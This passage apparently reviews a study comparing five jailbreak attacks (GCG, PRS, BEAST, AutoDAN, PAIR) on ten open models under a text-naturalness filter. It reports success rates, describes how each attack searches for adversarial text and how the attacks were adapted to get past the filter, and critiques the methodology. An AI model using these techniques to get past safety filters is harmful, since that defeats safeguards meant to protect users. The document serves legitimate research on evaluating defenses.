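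All five attacks targeted ten open models with the same 300 HarmBench requests, system prompt and judge. GCG and PRS both search for a string of tokens to add to the request, but GCG uses gradients and PRS makes random changes. BEAST adds text by beam search, AutoDAN evolves an introduction with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request.

Boreiko and colleagues adapted every attack to consider only candidates that pass the filter. The original versions of GCG and PRS produce such unnatural strings that the filter blocks nearly all of them, so comparing the unadapted attacks would have ranked the three more fluent ones highest.

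| Attack | Average success, no limit | Average success, adapted to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The order is the same in both columns. PRS also comes first on each of the ten models, with and without the limit, so its lead is solid. GCG's second place is less certain because, with the limit, it beats AutoDAN on six models and loses on four, and its average lead of about four points is roughly one standard error across models. A different selection of models could easily reverse their order.

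Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks that optimize individual tokens outperform those that use language models to write fluent text. Their evidence comes mostly from PRS, which differs from GCG in both its search and its use of a template. PRS places the request inside a fixed template, while GCG only adds tokens after the request. The template may account for much of the 58-point gap. Running both searches with the same template would test this. Yoo and colleagues made a similar comparison for classifiers by giving every search the same substitutes and constraints.

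Under a stricter limit that let through only 95% of natural text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate against Llama 2 7B, compared with 63% under the looser limit. This test does not show whether the other attacks would have kept their rankings. A stricter filter would also block more honest users. Even the looser one rejected 29% of the HarmBench requests translated into German and 69% of those translated into Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

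The attacks did not have equal computing budgets. Each kept its own stopping rule, except BEAST, which Boreiko and colleagues allowed to run longer than its original one minute. They measured computation in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation, which include work that a query count would miss, such as computing gradients or running a second language model. PRS also leads when they plot success against computation.

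In a smaller test on 50 requests, PRS succeeded on 62% whether the filter used counts of token pairs or Llama 2's own perplexity, but getting past the Llama 2 filter took about 4.5 times as much computation. With a fixed budget too small to finish that search, an attacker would have reported a lower success rate and might have overestimated how robust that filter made the model.
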